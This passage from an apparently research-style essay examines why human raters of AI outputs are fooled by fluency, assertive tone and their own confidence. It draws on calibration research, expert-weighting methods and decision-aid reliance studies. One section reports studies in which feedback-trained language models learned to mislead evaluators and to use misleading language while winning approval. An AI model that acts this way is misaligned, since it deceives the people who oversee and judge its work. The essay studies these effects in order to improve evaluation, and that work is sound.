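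People did take slightly longer with the hard font, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but Meyer and colleagues note that this may just be extra reading time. They also cite Thompson and colleagues (2013), who found no evidence that a hard font made people less confident in their answers. Ease of reading therefore doesn't raise confidence in every task, which limits the fluency account. In a reasoning problem, how readily the answer comes to mind may matter more, and "10 cents" comes to mind just as readily when the problem is printed in gray type.

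Meyer and colleagues thought in 2015 that hard-to-read fonts might still help people remember what they read, but the evidence since then has mostly gone against this too. Xie and colleagues (2018) combined 39 experiments with 3,135 participants and found no effect on learning. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read.

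### Effort that produces evidence

Faint type makes a rater spend effort on working out the letters, which gives no information about whether a claim is true. Looking up the claim, running a piece of code or solving the problem independently also takes effort, but it can reveal that an answer is wrong. The active physics classes probably helped for this reason. A student who attempts a problem can discover a gap in their understanding, whereas one who squints at a handout can't. (Some decision aids rely on the same idea by requiring people to think before they see the advice.)

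A step that makes rating harder is worth adding only if it could give raters a reason to change their judgment. Requiring raters to find the sentence in a source that supports a claim can do this, because sometimes there is no such sentence. A delay before the submit button becomes active can do it only if raters use the time to check something. Making the text itself hard to read doesn't help, and it takes raters' limited time and attention away from checking.

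Raters may report a higher workload because they have begun to check claims, or because the interface now puts the relevant document three menus deep.

### Assertive answers

An assertive tone misleads raters in a similar way to processing fluency, because they again treat a feature of the presentation as information about the content. The effect isn't strictly one of fluency, since assertive text isn't necessarily easier to read than cautious text. Hosking and colleagues expected this error when they ran their 2023 experiment, in which crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive outputs although the researchers found more.

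The same thing happened with inconsistencies, where an output misstates something in the user's request. The crowdworkers marked these in 5.0 percent of ordinary outputs and the researchers in 15.2 percent. For assertive outputs the figures were 2.6 and 19.3 percent, and for cautious ones 8.5 and 14.6 percent. To find an inconsistency, a rater only has to compare the output with a request on the same screen. So the difficulty of looking up facts can't fully explain why the crowdworkers missed errors.

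Hosking and colleagues also varied how complex the language was, and from this rough test, ease of reading doesn't appear to have been the cause. In simple language, the crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1 percent of outputs and the researchers in 25.0 percent. In complex language, the figures were 4.4 and 18.6 percent. The crowdworkers' count was between a fifth and a quarter of the researchers' in both cases, but less than a tenth with assertive outputs. An assertive tone seems to have misled the crowdworkers much more than simple language did.

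A rater's first impression of one quality may also affect their judgment of another. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, they correctly rated it less relevant, but they also rated it less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of .68. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may tend to sound assertive, and the correlation alone can't show which.

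The interface can influence which features raters take into account. When crowdworkers checked an output for a list of specific errors before scoring it, their overall scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of crowdworkers who gave only an overall score. This suggests that a checklist can make known errors count for more, though it doesn't show that the crowdworkers who used it found more of them.

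More recent work has separated tone from content. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants, 45 for each language paired with English, hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI model's reply, such as "I think it's." Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the model about 65 percent of the time, with rates from 55 percent in French to 79 percent in Japanese.

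Whether that is too much depends on how often confident replies are right. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was wrong in about 15 percent of the answers it worded with strong certainty. It was only slightly more accurate with strong wording than with weaker wording, and two models from Meta showed no significant difference. Relying on a model that is right 85 percent of the time can be reasonable when looking things up takes a lot of effort. But the participants had little reason to rely on it *more* because it sounded certain. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but a rater still needs to know whether a given model is more accurate when it sounds more certain before using its wording as a clue.

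Style can also determine which work people prefer when they see no difference in substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed the work of a human annotator and an AI annotator, who had each marked, explained and corrected ableist language. On individual sentences, participants agreed with each annotator about equally often, 72.3 percent of the time on average. Overall, 43.9 percent preferred the AI's annotations and 23.4 percent the human's, a difference the researchers attribute to style and structure. This preference does no harm if the annotations are equally good, but the participants' agreement doesn't establish that, because it isn't a test against correct answers. A developer who saw only the preference might conclude that the AI was more accurate.

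### Training for approval

If raters reward answers that merely seem right, training on their judgments could make wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the correctness of a model's outputs before and after such training. The training raised approval without a matching gain in correctness, and the evaluators made more mistakes:

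| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming problems, simple automatic tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so evaluators who guessed would have had an error rate of 50 percent. After the language model was trained with the task's own reward model, the evaluators' error rate was higher than that.

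There is now serious doubt about whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiment. The reading questions were about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model did not receive the stories at all, so it had no way to check whether an answer was right.

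Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model, and also switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. Correctness then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Correctness stayed close to chance when they used the new language model but kept the old restrictions on the text, so access to the full stories accounted for much of the gain. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

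In their reply, published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that many developers still cut texts short. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices. They seem right that the paper's results can't show how common the problem is in well-run training.

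The critique concerns how the model was trained, not how the evaluators' answers were scored, so the evaluators' errors are still informative. They support a narrower conclusion, that people can get worse at judging a model after developers train it against a judge that can't check its answers. A feedback interface that shows raters an answer without the source material puts them in much the same position as that judge, even though they may well find it quick and pleasant to use.

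Other recent results are mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent, while all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more frequent in a shopping test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, but models trained to predict human preferences picked a vague one that listed broad topics. The researchers did not recruit ordinary online participants for that comparison because the questions often required specialist knowledge. This one example suggests that readers who know a subject can sometimes reject a smooth but empty answer that an automated judge rewards.

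## What experts' confidence says about their accuracy

Experts know more than ordinary raters, but they do not always know when they are right. Researchers have tested this in medicine, clinical psychology and programming, among other fields. Experts who find out quickly and often whether they were right can become good judges of their own accuracy, but many others stay overconfident despite years of practice.

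### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Raters are well calibrated if they are right on 80 percent of the judgments they make with 80 percent confidence, 60 percent of those they make with 60 percent confidence, and so on. They have good resolution if their confidence is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. A rater who is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because that confidence doesn't help identify which judgments are wrong.

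The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both properties. For N judgments, it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who always reports 50 percent scores .25, however often they are right.

Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts. Sort the judgments into groups by stated confidence, so that group k has nₖ judgments with confidence fₖ, of which a share aₖ are correct. If a is the overall accuracy, then

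Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − aₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The part with (fₖ − aₖ)² is the calibration error, and the part with (aₖ − a)² is the resolution, which lowers the score. The remainder, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 percent.

Suppose raters make 100 judgments with each of two interfaces. With interface A, they are right 70 percent of the time and their average confidence is 75 percent. With interface B, they are right 66 percent of the time and their average confidence is 88 percent. The table also shows a hypothetical split between less confident and more confident judgments.

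| | Interface A | Interface B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 less confident judgments | 60% confidence, 56% correct | 80% confidence, 64% correct |
| 50 more confident judgments | 90% confidence, 84% correct | 96% confidence, 68% correct |
| All judgments | 75% confidence, 70% correct | 88% confidence, 66% correct |
| Calibration error | .0026 | .0520 |
| Resolution | .0196 | .0004 |
| Accuracy part, a(1 − a) | .2100 | .2244 |
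| Brier score | .1930 | .2760 |

Raters are more confident with B, but they make more mistakes and overstate their accuracy by 22 percentage points instead of 5. They would have had a better Brier score by reporting 50 percent every time. A developer who asked raters only about their confidence would choose B.

Low resolution is harder to correct than overconfidence. A developer who knows that raters overstate their accuracy by 22 points can subtract 22 from every report, but that doesn't show which labels are wrong. With A, 44 percent of the less confident half of judgments are wrong, compared with 16 percent of the more confident half, so the less confident half is worth rechecking. With B, the figures are 36 and 32 percent, so rechecking the less confident half would find only slightly more errors than rechecking the other half.

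A rater can be well calibrated without being accurate. Someone who chooses between two labels by flipping a coin and always reports 50 percent confidence has no calibration error, but the labels carry no information.

### Clinicians and difficult cases

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them practicing clinical psychologists, a four-part case study of a young man. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and reported how confident they were. Average confidence rose from 33 percent after the first part to 53 percent after the last, while accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 percent. Guessing among the five options would have given 20 percent. By the end, more than 90 percent of the participants were overconfident, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

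The study covered a single patient, and perhaps nobody could have answered the questions from that material. But the participants seem to have judged how much they could infer by how much they had read. Raters might do the same if an interface gives them a lot of irrelevant background. A source document that contains the disputed fact is different, because it can change the answer.

Physicians' confidence can also drop too little when cases get harder. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, revealing the history, examination and test results in stages. The physicians got 55.3 percent of the easier cases right and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, dropped only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a confidence of 7.2 means they expected to be right 72 percent of the time, they overestimated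 their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

The more confident physicians also requested fewer additional diagnostic tests. Confident raters may likewise be less likely to look up a claim, so an interface that raises their confidence could reduce checking.

The 58-point gap comes from only two hard cases, and almost anyone will look overconfident on cases chosen because doctors tend to get them wrong, so it is not an estimate of everyday overconfidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that overconfidence is largest on difficult questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones. Still, physicians who could tell that a case was hard should have lowered their confidence by much more than 0.8 points.

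Differences in confidence between experts may also be a poor guide to which of them to trust. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, the residents' average confidence explained only 3 percent of the variation in their average accuracy, a correlation of about .17. But their impressions of individual cases were related to accuracy. They rated the cases they got right as about 0.67 standard deviations less complex than the ones they got wrong, and reported putting about 0.81 standard deviations less effort into them.

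Reported effort can therefore help to identify doubtful items, even if it is no use for comparing people. But the residents were comparing cases, some of which really were easier than others, so the result doesn't show that making everything feel easier with a different interface leads to more correct answers.

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) notes that scholars of clinical judgment almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence. This could improve calibration, but if everyone lowers every estimate by the same amount, it won't change resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct judgments from incorrect ones.

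### Why experience may not correct overconfidence

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed in 1978 that people keep faith in poor judgment because they usually see the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 70 of the 100 would do the job well. If the manager chooses at random, about 14 of the 20 will do well. The manager sees a 70 percent success rate and may credit it to good judgment, without learning that about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well too. People also tend not to look for evidence that could prove them wrong, so experience can add to their apparent successes and their confidence without improving their skill.

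A developer who checks only the labels raters were unsure about would never find the mistakes raters made confidently, and the unchecked labels would appear to be fine.

A judgment sometimes produces the outcome that seems to confirm it. Hogarth later described an early 20th-century physician who was known for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted.

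Feedback on individual cases can help people match their confidence to their accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had Dutch medical interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned after each X-ray whether they were right, and a third also received an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. 116 interns finished the study.

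| Feedback during practice | Accuracy on new X-rays | Average confidence (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 5.74 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.38 |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 6.39 |

If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, interns without feedback overestimated their accuracy by about 8 points, while the other groups underestimated theirs by 1 and 4 points. Most of the change came from better diagnoses rather than lower confidence. An intern's average confidence also became a somewhat better predictor of accuracy, explaining 5 percent of the variation without feedback and 19 percent with explanations. On difficult X-rays it explained only 1 or 2 percent in every group, but only two of the test X-rays counted as difficult, which is too few to conclude that feedback doesn't work on hard material.

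Practicing on twenty cases with immediate answers improved the interns' accuracy by 16 to 19 points. But they took the test right after practicing, and Staal and colleagues did not check whether the gain lasted.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had very different views of expertise. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when professional intuition is reliable, and they agreed more than they had expected to, differing on little.

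Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires stable relationships between what an expert can observe and what is true or about to happen. The expert also needs enough practice to learn those relationships, with quick and unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. But a stock's price already reflects any public information that might predict its future price, so years of picking stocks teach very little.

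Kahneman and Klein recommend checking these conditions for accuracy instead of asking how confident the expert feels. They argue that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality, much as in Koriat's account of why popular answers feel right. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore produce great confidence. An AI answer that restates the same false claim in three paragraphs might have this effect on a rater.

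Kahneman had experienced this himself in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them. Periodic reports on overall accuracy may therefore correct overconfidence less than feedback on each case does, though one man's recollection is weak evidence for this.

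Weather forecasters are well placed to learn how much confidence to have in their forecasts, because they work with standard methods and physical regularities and find out the next day whether it rained. Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Even so, Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail. They call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and consider it the rule in most professions. An auditor, for instance, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud.

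Some rating of AI outputs can meet the conditions. A programmer judging a short function can run it and see immediately whether it fails a test. Someone comparing two essays on a medical question has no such test, and the most noticeable cues, such as an assertive tone, can mislead them.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were good at spotting irrelevant answers but not factual errors, which is an example of fractionated expertise. A developer who tested them only on relevance would trust them too much.

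Learning is even harder if a developer scores raters by how often they agree with one another, because raters then score well for making any mistake that most of them share. Hogarth calls a setting with misleading feedback a *wicked* environment, because people learn the wrong lesson from it. Most open-ended rating therefore seems closer to stock picking than to weather forecasting, unless the developer shows raters the correct answers.

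### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests experts before relying on them. Analysts use it, under the name of the classical model, to estimate uncertain quantities when data are scarce. It works as follows:

1. The analyst prepares a set of questions from the experts' field, usually ten or more, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't.
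2. For these questions and the real ones, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the high one.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, based on how often the correct answers fell into each of the four intervals that these values create.
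4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.
6. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

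If an expert is well calibrated, the four intervals should contain about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the correct answers. Call these expected shares pₖ and the observed shares sₖ. For N questions, the analyst computes

D = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

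With 20 questions, an expert whose intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 correct answers scores 1. If they contain 3, 7, 7 and 3, which means six surprises instead of two, D is about 6.1 and the score is about .10. If they contain 5 each, which means ten surprises, D is about 20.4 and the score is about .00014. If their information scores were equal, the expert with ten surprises would get roughly 1/750 of the weight of the expert with six. One or two experts can therefore end up with nearly all the weight.

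In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used 33 professional studies to compare Cooke's method with a simple average that gives every expert the same weight. Cooke's method outperformed the average in all but one study when both were scored on the same questions that had determined the weights. That comparison favors the method, so they also set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored both on the rest. The method then outperformed the average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

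The advantage of Cooke's method came from its narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the equally weighted average was better calibrated, but Cooke's method was about twice as informative. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Robert Clemen had questioned earlier evidence for the method in 2008, when he tested it on held-back questions and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time, as Clemen did, put performance weights at a disadvantage. The later results answer part of the criticism, although Cooke coauthored them. The known questions also have to resemble the real ones, and no statistical test on the known questions can show that they do. Kahneman and Klein's concept of fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt that skill on one kind of question carries over to another.

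Raters mostly choose between answers instead of estimating quantities, so a developer can't apply Cooke's formulas to them directly. But the developer can still weight raters by their results on questions with known answers. If raters make independent errors and each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, Bayes' rule gives a rater with accuracy p a vote of ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.39 for a rater who is right 80 percent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 percent of the time. The more accurate rater should outvote three raters who are right 60 percent of the time, however confident those three are.

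### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Experts can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, completed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools.

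The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were no better at predicting the result. Economists expected a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning researchers expected 38 percent.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, but even if AI had slowed the programmers by only 2 percent, their estimate would have been 22 points off. METR (2025) also considered people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

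One likely reason for the mistake is that the programmers, though experienced, never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Raters who try a new interface also lack this kind of comparison unless someone scores their work on both the old interface and the new one.

The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown doesn't describe current AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower) (METR, 2026).

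METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The programmers' liking for the tool had begun to distort the measurement of its effect. Something similar could happen in a trial of a rating aid if raters skip items they would have to rate without it.

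A fixed task avoids part of this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. That is strong progress between models, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the total gain from using AI.

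Across many studies, perceptions of AI coding tools are also more favorable than objective measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on these tools and sorted the reported effects on productivity:

| Type of measure | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
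| Objective | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 77 |

The difference was statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues treat the test as exploratory because some papers supplied several results. The two rows come largely from different studies and measure different things, so the 17-point gap is not an estimate of how far programmers overrate their tools. Most of the objective results were positive too, so perceptions often matched the direction of the measured effect.

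Part of the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or become slower, and researchers can't tell which from the answer. A survey that asks raters only whether an interface helped them has the same flaw.

Five of the eight results on how programmers assessed the AI itself were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. People can evidently believe a tool makes them more productive while doubting much of what it produces.

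## Decision aids: what people prefer and what helps them catch errors

A decision aid suggests an answer but leaves the final judgment to a person, who can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. In some experiments, people preferred the version of an aid whose errors they caught less often. Dislike isn't evidence of quality either, because a design that helps people catch bad advice can also make them less likely to follow good advice.

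### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If an aid is right in a share p of cases, the accuracy of a person who uses it is

accuracy = p · a(right) + (1 − p) · a(wrong)

where a(right) is the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and a(wrong) is their accuracy when it is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, the rate of under-reliance is 1 − a(right) and the rate of over-reliance is 1 − a(wrong). With more answers to choose from, a person can also reject wrong advice and then make a different mistake.

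Suppose an aid that chooses between two answers is right 90 percent of the time. A rater who always accepts its choice will be 90 percent accurate but catch none of its mistakes. A second rater who accepts 95 percent of the right advice and half of the wrong advice will be 90.5 percent accurate. The two raters are almost equally accurate, but only the second shows any ability to tell good advice from bad.

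Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for having this ability and acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that trust ratings don't measure it. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have no choice. Among the 22 studies the paper reviewed, design changes improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

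An aid can also change how much people rely on it without changing how often they are right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different styles of explanation led to different rates of reliance but similar accuracy. This is possible under the formula because accepting more advice raises a(right) but lowers a(wrong), and the two changes can cancel out.

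Relying too little on an aid can also lead to errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI model's answer, although the researchers had told them the model was historically right about 76 percent of the time. The more confident people were beforehand, the less likely they were to switch to the model's answer when it differed from theirs. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

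### Two kinds of explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people do better with the explanations they prefer. They simulated an aid that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. The aid was right about 75 percent of the 24 plates, and its advice came with one of two kinds of explanation:

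- Example-based explanations showed photos of four plates that the aid had classed as similar.
- Rule-like explanations listed the main ingredients that the aid had recognized.

Photos and ingredient lists could both expose a mistake. In one case, the aid confused churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, which people could discover by comparing the photos. In another, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon, but the plate held apples and beets.

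In the real version of the task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw advice with one kind of explanation for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

| | Rule-like explanations | Example-based explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people who preferred them | 63% | 37% |
| Share who trusted them more | 65% | 35% |
| Share who found them more helpful | 68% | 32% |
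| Accuracy when the advice was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred the rule-like explanations, but they caught more of the aid's errors with the examples. The 15-point difference on wrong advice was statistically significant, but the three-point difference on right advice was not. Each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

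People's opinions were a better guide to whether explanations were worth having. Those who saw explanations trusted the aid more and found it more helpful than the 19 people who saw advice alone. Accuracy was 74 percent with explanations, 68 percent with advice alone, and 46 percent for the 18 people without an aid.

Researchers often replace the real task with a simpler proxy task, in which people predict what the aid will decide. Buçinca and colleagues gave a proxy task to another 183 people and told them the true fat content of each plate. Sixty-two percent preferred the examples and 58 percent trusted them more, the reverse of the preference in the real task. Accuracy was 64 percent with both kinds of explanation.

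The researchers suspect that the reversal came from how closely people had to study the explanations. Nobody could predict the aid's decision without using the explanations, and 61 percent said the rule-like ones took more thought. In the real task, people could just accept the advice, and a list of ingredients may have made the aid look competent.

A small follow-up study supports this idea. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If a developer interviews raters while they work, the raters could therefore express a different preference than they would have when working silently.

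### How good the aid has to be

The better kind of explanation depends on how often the aid is right. With the accuracies from the real task, the formula gives

examples: 0.78p + 0.63(1 − p)

rules: 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

People should be equally accurate with examples and with rules when the aid is right about 83 percent of the time. If the aid is right 60 percent of the time, they should be 72.0 percent accurate with examples and 67.8 percent with rules. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the figures are 76.5 and 77.7 percent, so rules, the explanations people preferred, would be slightly better.

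That threshold is very uncertain because the three-point difference on correct advice could be due to chance. If the true difference is zero, examples are better for any aid that ever makes a mistake. If it is six points, rules become better once the aid is right more than 71 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate aid the same way, but they may not. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people adjusted how much they relied on an aid according to its accuracy, even when nobody told them how accurate it was.

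Catching wrong advice matters more when several raters judge each item, because an aid can lead them all to make the same mistake, and a majority vote may not correct it. Suppose eleven raters vote independently on each item, each with the accuracy measured in the food experiment.

| Accuracy of a majority vote of eleven | Rule-like explanations | Example-based explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the advice is right | 99% | 98% |
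| When the advice is wrong | 45% | 82% |

Examples would then be better unless the aid was right more than about 97 percent of the time. Real items differ in difficulty, and some wrong advice would fool nearly everyone, so voting would help less than this. Still, for a developer who collects several labels per item, over-reliance is probably a bigger problem than a single rater's accuracy would suggest.

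### Designs that make people think first

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to change when people see the advice. Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to work through a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

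Three forcing designs made people click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Two plain designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the aid's confidence when it was low. Other people worked without an aid. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient, followed by their average ratings from 1 to 5.

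| | No aid | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy on meals where the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

On meals where the aid was wrong, people with plain explanations were right 8 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people without an aid. The forcing designs recovered less than half of that loss. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

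The forcing designs made people think more about the advice and catch more errors, but they did not improve overall accuracy, perhaps because people also rejected more good advice. Rearranging the formula implies that when the advice was right, people were about 72 percent accurate with plain explanations, 67 percent with forcing and 40 percent without an aid.

These figures also suggest roughly when each design is worth using. Forcing should be better than plain explanations when the aid is right less than about 79 percent of the time. Forcing should be better than no aid when the aid is right more than about 45 percent of the time, and plain explanations should be better than no aid above about 56 percent. These thresholds come from rounded averages in a single experiment, so a developer shouldn't apply them to another task.

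Both groups with an aid would have done better by always accepting its choice of ingredient, which was right 75 percent of the time. People given plain explanations made almost as many mistakes on meals where the advice was right as on meals where it was wrong, because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. Reducing over-reliance alone would therefore leave many of their errors uncorrected.

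### Liking and performance in the forcing experiment

People were least accurate without an aid, and they also liked working that way least. So their preference for having an aid was sensible overall, even though the aid made them worse at judging the meals it got wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the advice was wrong, which they describe as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well people perform with it. The evidence for a trade-off between designs is weaker than this description implies. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the plain ones, but average trust and preference did not differ significantly.

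Part of the negative correlation between trust and accuracy may come from differences between people. The researchers measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. With an aid, the higher half found the right ingredient 67 percent of the time and the lower half 44 percent. The higher half also reported slightly less trust, though that difference was not significant. If people with a higher need for cognition are both more accurate and more skeptical, trust and accuracy will be negatively correlated even if the aid's design makes no difference.

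Looking at the two halves separately gives better evidence that people can dislike a design that helps them:

| | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher need for cognition: accuracy on wrong advice | 8% | 29% |
| Higher need for cognition: preference (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Lower need for cognition: accuracy on wrong advice | 9% | 26% |
| Lower need for cognition: preference (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.86 |

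Forcing helped both halves catch errors. The half who enjoy hard thinking more liked it significantly less than plain explanations, while the other half showed no significant preference. When the researchers also required the best replacement ingredient, only the half who enjoy hard thinking more improved significantly when the advice was wrong. The people who gained most from forcing therefore liked it less than plain explanations, and a developer who asked only for their opinions would not discover that it helped them most.

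### Where forced thinking falls short

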